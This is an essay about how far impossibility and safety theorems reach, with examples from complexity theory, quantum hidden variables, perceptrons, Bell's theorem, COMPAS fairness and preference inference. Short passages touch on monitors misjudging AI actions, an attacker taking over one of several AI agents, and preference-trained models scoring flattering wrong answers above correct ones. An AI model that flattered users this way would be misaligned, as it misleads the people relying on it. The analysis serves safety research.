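A result can settle a question in theory without changing anything in practice. When distances obey the ordinary rules, a 1976 algorithm quickly finds a delivery route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) reports that in 2020 researchers lowered this factor by 1/10^36. If the shortest route were a light-year long, the improvement in the guarantee would be much smaller than a proton. But it disproved some researchers' belief that 1.5 was the limit.

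The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and for decades nobody could reduce the exponent. The 3SUM hypothesis is that no algorithm can. In October 2026 Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, with an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm and verified the paper's main results in Lean.

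Ignoring constant factors, the new algorithm is faster by a factor of n^0.0008. For a billion numbers, that factor is about 1.017, which saves less than 2% of the running time. To halve the time, n would have to be 2^1250, or about 10^376, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. The constant factors also matter. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call them "enormous" and the algorithms "potentially impractical in their current form".

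The refutation matters greatly to theory because researchers had used the hypothesis as evidence that many other problems were hard. Problems equivalent to 3SUM now have faster algorithms too. For others, such as finding three points on a line, that evidence is gone, but nobody has found a faster algorithm. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented a different algorithm that also runs faster than n², so the result doesn't depend on one technique.

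A calculation like this goes out of date quickly. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, listed a Lean-verified exponent of 1.962 by 11 October. Again ignoring constants, that would cut the running time by about 55% for a billion numbers and by half for about 84 million. Whether the result matters in practice now depends mostly on the constants. Bill Gasarch suggests in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) that researchers could adopt a weaker hypothesis, with a limit of 1.5 instead of 2, at least until an AI beats that limit too.

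A result later that month had an even wider gap between theory and practice. 3-SAT is the problem of making a logical formula true when each clause has three terms. Under the exponential time hypothesis, the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis, as did Anthropic in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input. Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, places the algorithm among "galactic algorithms", which are too slow for anyone ever to run.

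Refuting a hypothesis also doesn't disprove the results derived from it. Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the hardness results derived from the exponential time hypothesis may still be true. The refutation defeats any argument that checking an AI is intractable because the hypothesis holds, but it doesn't provide a practical way to check the AI.

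### How large is the loss in a safety theorem?

The practical loss implied by a safety theorem depends on the minimum error rate per decision, the number of decisions and the harm from each error. The containment theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues allows an arbitrarily small error rate, so it provides no minimum above zero for this calculation.

Suppose someone proved a stronger theorem, that every monitor misjudges at least one AI action in a trillion. A system that takes a billion actions a day would suffer at least one misjudgement every thousand days on average. That rate is fine if the worst result is the deletion of a file that has a backup, but it is far too high if one misjudged action could do irreversible damage to a whole country. In that case, the developers should limit which actions the system can take at all.

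Some lower bounds rule out nothing when you plug in specific numbers. Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on a model's hallucination rate is the share of facts that appear only once in the training data minus the model's miscalibration. If 5% of facts appear once and the miscalibration is 10%, the bound is −5%, which every model satisfies because a rate can't be negative. This could well happen with chatbots, because further training of the base model often makes calibration worse.

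For results about how a problem's difficulty grows with its size, such as NP-hardness, the useful number is the size at which the problem becomes too slow to solve. That size is far larger than Agarwal's network with 32 hidden units and far smaller than the networks behind chatbots.

A relaxed requirement can also be achievable in theory but impractical. Suppose that two computers must either both act or both do nothing, over a link that may lose any message. No deterministic protocol can guarantee this if the computers must also act whenever they are asked to and every message gets through. Randomizing the protocol can reduce the risk, but George Varghese and Nancy Lynch proved that with r rounds of messages, the worst-case chance that only one computer acts is at least 1/(r + 1). Reducing the risk to one in a million therefore takes about a million rounds, so buying a more reliable link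 is almost certainly more practical.

### When the theorem should change the plan

Sometimes no acceptable relaxation helps. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) considers computers that may be faulty and send false messages. Computer A sends an order to B and C. If A is working correctly, every other working computer must follow the order. The working computers must all do the same thing even if A is faulty.

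Suppose computer A sends orders to computers B and C. Honest computers must do the same thing, and they must follow A's order if A is honest. One liar among the three is enough to make this impossible. Say A tells B to proceed, but C reports that A said to stop. B can't tell whether A or C is lying, so it has to proceed in case A is honest. But if A is the liar and did tell C to stop, C is in the same position as B and has to stop. B and C are then both honest but do different things.

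None of the four relaxations rescues the plan:

- *Approximately right.* Lamport and colleagues proved that agreeing on roughly the same time to act is just as hard as agreeing exactly.
- *Typical inputs.* The liar chooses what to send, so there is no typical case to rely on.
- *Tossing coins.* Anna Karlin and Andrew Yao showed that no randomised protocol for three computers succeeds more than two-thirds of the time in the worst case.
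- *Abstaining.* If the computers may stop whenever reports conflict, one liar can stop them every time.

Some conflicts between fairness criteria are similar, because even meeting the criteria approximately is impossible when groups differ enough.

In cases like these the system has to change, and the theorem's assumptions can help identify what to change. Lamport and colleagues showed that adding a fourth computer is enough to cope with one that sends false messages, and that three are enough if they sign their messages with signatures that nobody can forge. Similarly, suppose a developer wants three AI agents to coordinate through private, unsigned messages when an attacker may have taken over one of them. Adding a fourth agent or signing the messages will fix that design, but more capable agents or longer testing won't.

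## Impossibility theorems that were read too strongly

Many physicists once believed John von Neumann had proved that no deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics. Later, many AI researchers believed Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved that neural networks were a dead end. In both cases the mathematics was sound, but the theorem covered much less than people thought.

### Von Neumann's proof

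Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of a measurement's possible results. In older physics, probabilities came from ignorance. Someone who knew how every molecule in a gas was moving, for example, wouldn't need them. So physicists wondered whether quantum systems also have unseen properties, called hidden variables, that fix each result in advance.

In a book published in 1932, von Neumann considered large collections of systems and wrote Exp(R) for the average result of measuring a quantity R on a collection. One of his assumptions was that

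Exp(R + S) = Exp(R) + Exp(S)

for any two quantities, even two that nobody can measure together. This hardly looks like an assumption. A town's average income is its average income from wages plus its average income from everything else, and the rule also holds for every collection that quantum mechanics describes.

If hidden variables exist, systems with the same hidden-variable values all give the same result for a given measurement, so the average is that result. For these systems, the assumption then requires the value of a sum to equal the sum of the values.

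This rule fails for spin, a property of particles such as electrons. In suitable units, measuring an electron's spin along any direction gives +1 or −1. Let X and Y be the spin along two directions at right angles. Measuring X + Y, as quantum mechanics defines it, takes a separate experiment along the direction halfway between them, and always gives √2 or −√2. But the values of X and Y can only add up to 2, 0 or −2. So if the assumption holds for each group, the electron can't have had fixed values all along.

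Von Neumann's own proof is more general. He also assumed that each physical quantity corresponds to a mathematical object called a Hermitian operator, and that the operator for a sum is the sum of the operators. From these assumptions he derived the standard quantum formula for averages, Exp(R) = Tr(UR), where the operator U describes the collection. He then showed that no U makes the result of every measurement certain.

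The gap is that quantum mechanics requires averages to add up only for collections that an experimenter can prepare, which could mix many values of the hidden variables. Nothing requires them to add up for each value separately. For example, in a small model similar to one that the physicist John Bell published in 1966, an electron for which X is certain to be +1 has a hidden number λ that is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Measuring its spin at an angle θ to the first direction gives +1 if λ is less than cos θ, and −1 otherwise. The probability of +1 is (1 + cos θ)/2, as quantum mechanics predicts.

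| Hidden number λ | Probability | X | Y | Measured X + Y | Values of X and Y added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 | √2 | 2 |
| 0 to 0.71 | 35% | 1 | −1 | √2 | 0 |
| 0.71 to 1 | 15% | 1 | −1 | −√2 | 0 |
| Average | | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns differ for every value of λ, but their averages are equal. So this model is deterministic and gives the right probabilities for every spin measurement on the electron.

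### Hermann, Bohm and Bell

The German philosopher Grete Hermann published the objection in 1935. She wrote that von Neumann's proof "stands or falls with" the assumption that averages add. They add for systems that share a wave function, which is their quantum description, but he hadn't shown that they add for a smaller group of those systems that also shares some further property. Assuming that they do means assuming that no such property affects the results, which is what he needed to prove.

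Scientists almost completely ignored Hermann's refutation for nearly 30 years, according to *Grete Hermann* (2008). The reasons may have been mundane. Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, notes that her essay appeared in a specialised philosophy series and that her summary for a science journal didn't mention von Neumann. She also wasn't campaigning for hidden variables, because discussions with Werner Heisenberg had convinced her that physics didn't need them. Heisenberg and Niels Bohr had read an earlier version of her argument in 1933. Their colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, answering for Bohr, immediately conceded that the mathematics alone couldn't exclude a deterministic extension of quantum mechanics.

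In 1952 David Bohm published a complete counterexample. In his theory every particle always has a definite position, and a wave guides its motion. The theory reproduces the results of ordinary quantum mechanics, but its measurements don't always reveal values that existed beforehand. For instance, a particle at rest in a closed box can be found moving when someone measures its momentum, because the measurement changes the guiding wave.

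Bohm's papers convinced Bell that something was wrong with von Neumann's proof, which he later told a magazine was "not merely false but *foolish*". In his 1966 analysis, Bell objected to the same step as Hermann, apparently without knowing of her work. He also proved a narrower impossibility theorem that does not rely on that step.

### Did von Neumann make the mistake?

Some philosophers of physics think that Bell misread von Neumann. Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, points out that when two quantities can't be measured together, we have no procedure for measuring their sum. Von Neumann knew this, and said that in such cases the sum is characterised "only in an implicit way". Bub and Dieks take him to be defining the sum as whatever quantity has the right average, so the averages add by definition. The last column of the table shows this quantity. The operator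 for X + Y describes the column before it, so the assumption about operators is the one that fails. On this reading, von Neumann proved only that a hidden-variable theory must break the link between physical quantities and operators, and Bohm's theory does break it.

Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, answer that von Neumann's assumption about operators already defines the sum as the quantity in the "measured" column. With that definition, the rule about averages is a claim that could be false, and it fails for each value of λ. Nothing is lost by giving it up for the hidden states, since ordinary quantum mechanics never needs it there. Yet von Neumann blamed the assumptions about operators and seems never to have considered dropping the rule about averages.

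Von Neumann's critics and defenders agree that his assumptions can't all hold for each value of the hidden variables. They disagree about which assumption a hidden-variable theory should give up and about what he thought he had shown. Dieks makes a good case that von Neumann was more careful than his reputation suggests, since he allowed that quantum mechanics might be false and called it an exaggeration to say that causality was finished. But von Neumann also wrote that the established results of quantum mechanics "can never be re-derived" with hidden variables, and Bohm did re-derive them. So Mermin and Schack seem right that there was an oversight, even if "foolish" is unfair.

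*Hidden Variables* (2024) suggests that a mistranslated German word may have led people to mistake von Neumann's analysis for a failed proof. The mistranslation can't explain Hermann's objection, because she read him in German.

Dieks argues against the standard story that von Neumann persuaded physicists that hidden variables were impossible until Bell exposed the error. He opens his paper by summarizing that story, and *Provability of Consistency* (2026) mistakenly quotes the summary as Dieks's own account.

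### What Minsky and Papert proved

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron is a neural network from the late 1950s. Each of its units multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds up the results. The unit outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

Exclusive-or is the function that equals 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. No single unit can compute it. Suppose that a unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t did:

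1. Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so t is at least 0.
2. Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > t.
3. Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > t.
4. Therefore w₁ + w₂ > 2t, and 2t is at least t because t isn't negative. So inputs 1 and 1 also give 1, but exclusive-or requires 0.

Olazaran (1991) shows in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that one extra unit solves the problem. This "hidden" unit receives both inputs with weight 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives both inputs with weight 1 and the hidden unit's output with weight −2.

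| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

The machines in Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) are more powerful than a single unit. A grid of input points feeds a middle layer of association units, each of which can compute any function of the points connected to it. An output unit combines their results using weights, which are the only part of the machine that training changes. Minsky and Papert defined the order of such a perceptron as the largest number of points connected to any one association unit. They thought these machines were interesting only if the order stayed small, so that each association unit computed something simple and local.

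Their best-known theorem concerns parity, the question of whether the number of active points is odd. For two points, parity is the same as exclusive-or. For n points, they proved that at least one association unit must connect to all n of them. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose a perceptron of order k computes parity. Parity depends only on how many points are active, so the perceptron still works if we rearrange the points. The average of all the rearranged versions works too.
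2. In the averaged perceptron, the total at the output unit depends only on the number m of active points. It is a polynomial in m of degree at most k, because no association unit connects to more than k points.
3. As m goes from 0 to n, the right answer changes at every step, so the total must cross the threshold n times.
4. A polynomial of degree k can cross a given level at most k times. Therefore k is at least n.

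Rosenblatt's Mark 1 machine had 400 input points and connected each association unit to at most 40 of them, so it could not compute parity over its whole grid.

They also studied connectedness, which is whether the active points form a single figure. The order this requires grows without limit as the grid grows, and a grid of 100 by 100 points needs association units that each connect to many hundreds of points. A simpler proof, which reuses the exclusive-or argument, covers association units that each cover only a small circle. It uses a long figure in two pieces, drawn so that altering either end joins the pieces but altering both leaves two pieces again. No circle reaches both ends, so the two alterations contribute separately to the total. If each alteration alone lifts the total above the threshold, both together must lift it further, and the perceptron wrongly reports a single figure.

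A less local network can compute parity despite these theorems. One such network has a hidden unit for each point, and hidden unit j outputs 1 when at least j points are active. The output unit gives the hidden units weights of +1, −1, +1 and so on, and has a threshold of 0.5. When m points are active, only the first m hidden units output 1, so the weighted total is 1 if m is odd and 0 if m is even. The theorem still holds, since every hidden unit connects to every point.

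Minsky and Papert's view of networks with several trainable layers was only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. In the 1960s nobody had a good method for training the hidden units in such networks. Backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the output to adjust the weights in every layer, became widely known only in the 1980s.

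### Did the book stop neural network research?

In an interview published in 1981, Minsky said that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons up to 1969, "but our book put a stop to those."

Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and found that the decline had started earlier. By the mid-1960s Bernard Widrow's group was moving from neural networks to signal processing for antennas and telephone systems. The group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for its neural network machine in 1966 and turned to robotics. Rosenblatt carried on but couldn't get funding for the large machines he wanted. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was the main source of large grants, and it favoured symbolic AI, which is based on explicit symbols and rules. A former official at the Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main funder, told Olazaran that a large machine would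 have been pointless with the hardware of the time.

The book's arguments might have caused some of this, because Minsky had been making many of them at conferences since the late 1950s, but the book itself was published in 1969, too late to have caused any of it. Olazaran describes the book as the final push. A later article, *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996), argues that the rise of symbolic AI led people to believe the proofs had ruled out further progress, and that this belief helped to legitimise symbolic AI.

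Neural network researchers objected at the time. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block wrote in 1970 that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the final structure. He added that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either. But Block could only say that deeper networks were promising, because he had no good way to train them.

The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that the AI community as a whole grew steadily during the 1970s. Membership of the main American computing society's AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. This growth fits Olazaran's account, in which people and money went to a rival approach, but it doesn't measure how much the book contributed to that shift.

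The book probably did more to keep newcomers out than to drive researchers away. Minsky said that he and Papert had proved all the easy conjectures and left nothing for students to do. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks throughout the period, recalled the "dampening effects" of Minsky and Papert's hostility. But all of them had a stake in the dispute. In The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, Papert calls the standard history a romantic story with "fairytale resonances" in which he has been given a part. Research also continued on a small scale, especially in Europe.

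### Questions to ask of an impossibility theorem today

An impossibility theorem rules something out only if its assumptions hold for that thing. Averages add for every quantum state that anyone has prepared, and small local units were what engineers could build in the 1960s, so both assumptions seemed natural. But people used the theorems to dismiss unfamiliar things, such as hidden states and networks that nobody had built yet. People could make the same mistake with Agarwal's theorem about verifiers that only observe behaviour, because most testing today works that way but later methods may not.

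*Which theorem supports this sentence?* Von Neumann was one of the great mathematicians of his time, and Minsky helped found one of the three leading AI laboratories. Their opinions deserved attention, but readers treated some of them as proven. No theorem supported Minsky's word "sterile" or von Neumann's remark that there was "no reason and no excuse" to keep talking about causality in nature, which rested partly on the success of quantum mechanics. No theorem supports Alfonseca and colleagues' claim that a restricted superintelligence would be useless, either.

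People who repeat a theorem's headline conclusion may not have read the proof, so it is worth asking them to name its assumptions. Bell couldn't read von Neumann's proof when Bohm's papers appeared, because the book had no English translation until 1955. Minsky compared *Perceptrons* to the Necronomicon, a book in H. P. Lovecraft's stories that many people know of and few have read.

*Does a counterexample to the headline already exist?* Louis de Broglie had proposed an early form of Bohm's theory by 1927, five years before von Neumann's book. Dieks reports that after Bohm revived the idea, de Broglie admitted he had overrated how general von Neumann's theorem was. Neural network researchers knew by 1961 that hidden units could overcome some limits of a single layer. The claim that nobody can prove anything useful about a complex program also has a counterexample, because researchers have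 formally verified an operating system.

A counterexample also shows what we must accept to escape the theorem. In Bohm's theory, a measured momentum depends partly on the measuring apparatus, and Albert Einstein, Wolfgang Pauli and Heisenberg all objected to this. For parity, the network uses hidden units that connect to every point on the grid. These connections were hard to provide in Rosenblatt's time, but a modern computer can easily handle them for 400 points.

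## Impossibility theorems that were ignored or dismissed

Some sound theorems with modest assumptions have had too little influence. John Bell objected to von Neumann's proof and soon proved a theorem about hidden variables that avoids the disputed step, but almost nobody worked on it for several years.

### Bell's theorem

In Bohm's theory, the setting of one measuring device can instantly affect a particle far away. In a paper dated 1964, Bell proved that every hidden-variable theory that agrees with quantum mechanics must have this feature.

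A simple version of the argument uses pairs of entangled particles. Alice measures the spin of one particle and Bob, far away, measures the spin of the other. Each picks one of three directions, 120 degrees apart, at random. Quantum mechanics predicts that they always get opposite results when they pick the same direction. Suppose that nothing Alice does can affect Bob's particle, and the reverse:

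1. Alice can find out what Bob would get in any direction by measuring her own particle in that direction. Since this doesn't affect his particle, it must already have a fixed result, + or −, for each direction. Her particle must have the opposite results.
2. Alice's particle has three fixed results but only two possible values, so at least two of the three are equal.
3. If Alice measures along one of those two directions and Bob along the other, they get opposite results.
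4. The three directions form three pairs, and this happens for at least one of them. So when Alice and Bob pick different directions, their results must be opposite at least a third of the time.

Quantum mechanics predicts a quarter, so no theory in which particles are unaffected by distant measurements can reproduce all its predictions. Most experimenters take for granted the other main assumption, that Alice's and Bob's choices of direction are independent of the particles' hidden properties.

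Freire (2006), in *Philosophy Enters the Optics Laboratory*, counts only three papers that cited Bell's theorem before a group of physicists took it up in 1969. Bell wrote one of them, and the other two missed the point. That count alone is weak evidence of neglect, because Freire also estimates that the average physics paper gets fewer than ten citations in total. Stronger evidence is that experts on hidden variables overlooked the theorem. Bohm helped organise a conference on alternatives to quantum theory in July 1969, and none of the prominent participants Freire lists cited Bell's work. They included von Weizsäcker, who had answered Grete Hermann's objection to von Neumann in 1933.

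Bell had published in a new journal that closed in 1968, which probably contributed to the neglect, but Freire mainly blames the widespread view that hidden variables were a matter for philosophers. A popular textbook stated that the controversy could "no longer be decided by any further experimental observations". That was fair for Bohm's theory, which makes the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics, but wrong for the theories that Bell's theorem covers, whose predictions differ from those of quantum mechanics in ways an experiment can detect.

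In 1969 John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt derived a version of Bell's inequality that could be tested with imperfect equipment. The first two experiments with photons gave conflicting results, but two more in the mid-1970s supported quantum mechanics. In 1982 Alain Aspect published an experiment that changed the measurement settings while the photons were in flight. When Aspect had first described the plan to Bell, Bell asked whether he had a permanent job and warned him that most physicists thought the subject was for crackpots.

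Only 144 papers had cited Bell's theorem by 1982, but more than 2,000 had by June 2005. By then, entanglement had become the basis of quantum cryptography and computing. In 2022, John Clauser, Alain Aspect and Anton Zeilinger won the Nobel Prize for their experiments.

### Two ways for a risk score to be fair

COMPAS scores defendants in the United States on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their record over the next two years. Among those who were not charged again, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher-risk. Northpointe, which sells COMPAS, answered that the score was equally accurate for both groups.

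Both could be right, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a tool flags some people as high risk. Four numbers describe how it treats a group:

- The base rate p is the share of the group who reoffend.
- The predictive value v is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- The miss rate m is the share of reoffenders whom the tool doesn't flag.
- The false positive rate f is the share of non-reoffenders whom it does flag.

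In a group of N people, pN reoffend and the tool flags (1 − m)pN of them. These make up a share v of everyone it flags, so it must also flag (1 − m)pN × (1 − v)/v people who don't reoffend. Dividing by the number of non-reoffenders, (1 − p)N, gives

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this formula to explain the dispute. If v and m are the same for two groups but p differs, then f must differ too. If the tool catches anyone, the only exception is when its flags are never wrong, because f is then zero for both groups.

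Here are two groups of 1,000 people, with a predictive value of 70% and a miss rate of 30% in both.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Flagged in total | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 13% |

A person who would never reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a high-risk label in the first group as in the second.

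Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They considered three conditions: the probabilities are correct within each group, the average score of reoffenders is the same in both groups, and the average score of non-reoffenders is the same in both groups. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or both groups reoffend at the same rate. According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, four research groups independently reached the same conclusion, and Kleinberg had started out hoping to fix the problem.

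The theorem only partly excuses COMPAS's higher false positive rate for Black defendants. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If predictive values and miss rates were equal across the two groups, the false positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. But COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders, which widened the gap. A score with equal predictive values could instead have had equal false positive rates and missed a larger share of Black reoffenders. Some imbalance was unavoidable, but people could choose which one. Chouldechova also reinterpreted the scores so that they were wrong equally often about both groups, though they were then no longer equally predictive. Broward County told ProPublica that it had made no changes.

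People had overlooked the conflict between definitions of fairness before. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) notes that researchers on educational and employment tests had shown in the 1960s and 1970s that several of these definitions can't all hold at once.

Demands for both kinds of fairness also continued after 2016. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) would have banned any pretrial risk tool that wasn't "free of bias". To qualify, a tool had to "predict successfully at the same rate" for protected classes and everyone else, and its rate of error had to be balanced between them. If "predict successfully" means equal predictive value and balanced error means equal miss and false positive rates, the bill would have banned nearly every useful tool wherever base rates differ. If "predict successfully" means equal overall accuracy, a tool could comply. A tool with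 a miss rate and a false positive rate of 30% in every group is right 70% of the time in each, whatever the base rates. A legislator who knew the theorem would have seen that the bill needed to specify which meaning it intended.

Opponents objected that the requirement might block reforms that rely on such tools. The sponsor, Greg Chaney, told MuckRock (*Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*) that he would rather lose the tools than use biased ones. That is a consistent response to the theorem. The legislature replaced the ban with transparency rules, and the governor signed the bill in March 2019.

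### Is near-equality good enough?

Few people need the rates to be exactly equal. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that the theorem has discouraged people too much, because many combinations of rates become possible once a gap of a few percentage points is acceptable. (This is Andrew Bell, not the physicist.)

The two groups in the example show how this works. Spreading the gap over all three measures makes it much less striking:

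| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive value | 74% | 66% |
| Miss rate | 34% | 26% |
| False positive rate | 23% | 16% |

No gap here is larger than 8 points, compared with 17 before. Bell and colleagues use a limit of 5 points in an illustration with the same base rates, and that limit is harder to meet. If the miss rates stay near 30%, the predictive values have to rise to about 81%. If the predictive values stay near 70%, the tool has to miss about 63% of reoffenders.

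Bell and colleagues also tested the idea on five real datasets, using a computer to search for lists of people that were 70% correct and had nearly equal rates across groups. The search found some in most of the cases they highlight, but none for German exam results among rural and urban students in Ukraine, where the base rates differ by 18 points. However, the search used everyone's actual outcome to choose the lists. The experiment therefore shows what is mathematically possible, and a tool that has to predict outcomes may do much worse.

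Near-equality also doesn't contradict the theorem. Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Smola and Smola quantified the tradeoff between two related criteria, equal error rates and flagging the same share of each group. If a tool flags 70% of reoffenders and 20% of non-reoffenders in both groups, a difference of 50 points, and the base rates are 20 points apart, then the shares flagged must differ by 50% of 20, or 10 points.

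Bell and colleagues are right to criticise anyone who concludes from the theorem that fairness is hopeless. But someone who wants a fair tool still has to work out how large the gaps will be and who will bear them.

### Can behaviour reveal what someone wants?

One plan for making AI do what people want is to have it infer their preferences from their behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for a reward function that explains the behaviour. But people make mistakes, so an observer has to work out both what they want and how poorly they pursue it.

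*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a person's behaviour isn't enough to determine both their reward function R and their planner p, the rule that turns any reward function into a policy. In this setup, the observer knows the person's policy π perfectly and looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π.

Consider a keen but mediocre chess player. The natural explanation is that she wants to win and plans imperfectly. At least four other explanations fit every move she would ever make:

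| Planner | What she wants |
|---|---|
| Produces the same moves whatever she wants | Nothing |
| Always does what she wants most at that moment | To make exactly the moves she makes |
| Always does what she wants least at that moment | To avoid exactly the moves she makes |
| Her real planner, but aiming at the opposite of what she wants | To lose |

Asking her doesn't help, since her answer is one more piece of behaviour and the planner can explain that too.

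Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair that fits can be used to compute π, so no pair can be much simpler than π. A short program can build each of the first three explanations from π, so they are all close to the simplest possible. The fourth is the natural explanation with two minus signs added, so it is about as simple as the natural one. One of these two may be a few bits shorter, but which one depends on the programming language.

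These results assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations like adding a minus sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the natural explanation is much more complex than the first three, because it has to specify exactly how biased a person is in every situation. They argue for this at length but state it only as a conjecture. The theorem doesn't depend on this conjecture, because simplicity isn't enough to tell wanting to win from wanting to lose.

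Yet people infer each other's preferences all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that an AI would need such assumptions too.

### Do current training methods answer the theorem?

Developers train chatbots partly on comparisons, in which a person sees two answers and picks the better one. The usual method gives each answer x a score r(x) and assumes that

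Pr[A chosen over B] = 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

The formula assumes that people usually pick the answer they value more and that their mistakes are random, which Armstrong and Mindermann call noisy rationality. If we reverse the sign of every score and assume that people usually pick the answer they value less, the formula gives the same probabilities, so no number of comparisons can show which version is right. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the chatbot without a separate scoring model, starts from the same formula.

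So these methods avoid the theorem by adding an assumption, usually without stating it. The formula looks like a routine statistical choice, but it is also a claim about when to trust human judgement. That claim is reasonable when people can easily tell which answer is better, but it fails when their mistakes follow a pattern. If people choose a flattering wrong answer over a blunt correct one 60% of the time, the method scores the flattering answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Collecting more comparisons makes that estimate more precise but does not correct the error.

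Other methods in use in 2025 and 2026 avoid part of the problem. If a program can check an answer, for instance by running tests on code, nobody has to infer a preference, because someone has already defined success. In Constitutional AI, a model grades answers against written principles, but it still has to interpret words such as "helpful" using what it learned from human writing. That writing is full of judgements about what people want and when they are being foolish, so it is probably the best source for the missing assumptions. But relying on those judgements is also an assumption, and behaviour alone can't confirm it.

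None of this refutes the theorem, but a method can still work well if its assumptions about people are roughly true. Someone who claims that, without such assumptions, enough data about behaviour will reveal what people really want is ignoring the theorem.

### Signs of underreading

A reply that attacks a theorem's tone, title or field may be avoiding its content. Physicists who dismissed Bell's theorem as philosophy didn't have to say which step they rejected. A bad title deserves criticism, but correcting it doesn't change the formal statement.

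A serious reply to an impossibility theorem names an assumption that fails or a prediction that will turn out wrong. Louis de Broglie gave such a reply to Bell's theorem in the 1970s, when he suggested that entanglement disappears once two particles are far enough apart. If so, quantum mechanics would be wrong and local hidden variables could survive. Experiments could test this, and they went against him. His former student Georges Lochak wrote in 1978 that Bell's attempt could not say "anything decisive about the existence of hidden variables", a claim that no experiment could check.

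Armstrong and Mindermann report that most of the ad hoc fixes they heard came from a wish to escape the result. One fix required the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes the first three explanations of the chess player, but the explanation in which she wants to lose meets the requirement whenever the natural explanation does.

The hardest sign to spot is a counterexample that omits one of the theorem's requirements. Northpointe defended COMPAS as unbiased because it was equally predictive for both groups and, as ProPublica reported, dismissed the figures on wrong predictions as of "no practical use" to people working in criminal justice. The conflict arises only when equal predictive value and equal error rates are both required. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns that studies reporting a single fairness measure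 can hide the trade-off in the same way.

Dropping a requirement is fine if it is done openly. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes an approach that requires accurate probabilities from the scores and equal error rates across groups from the decisions based on them, while the predictive values of those decisions can differ. If a vendor says its tool avoids the conflict, a buyer can ask for each group's base rate, predictive value and miss rate, and use the formula to calculate the false positive rates.

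## Reading a theorem that promises safety

A guarantee theorem is about a mathematical model of a system. Before relying on the theorem, a reader needs to know what the model leaves out and who will ensure that the theorem's conditions hold once the real system is running. Cryptographers and software engineers have faced both problems for decades.

### Security proofs in cryptography

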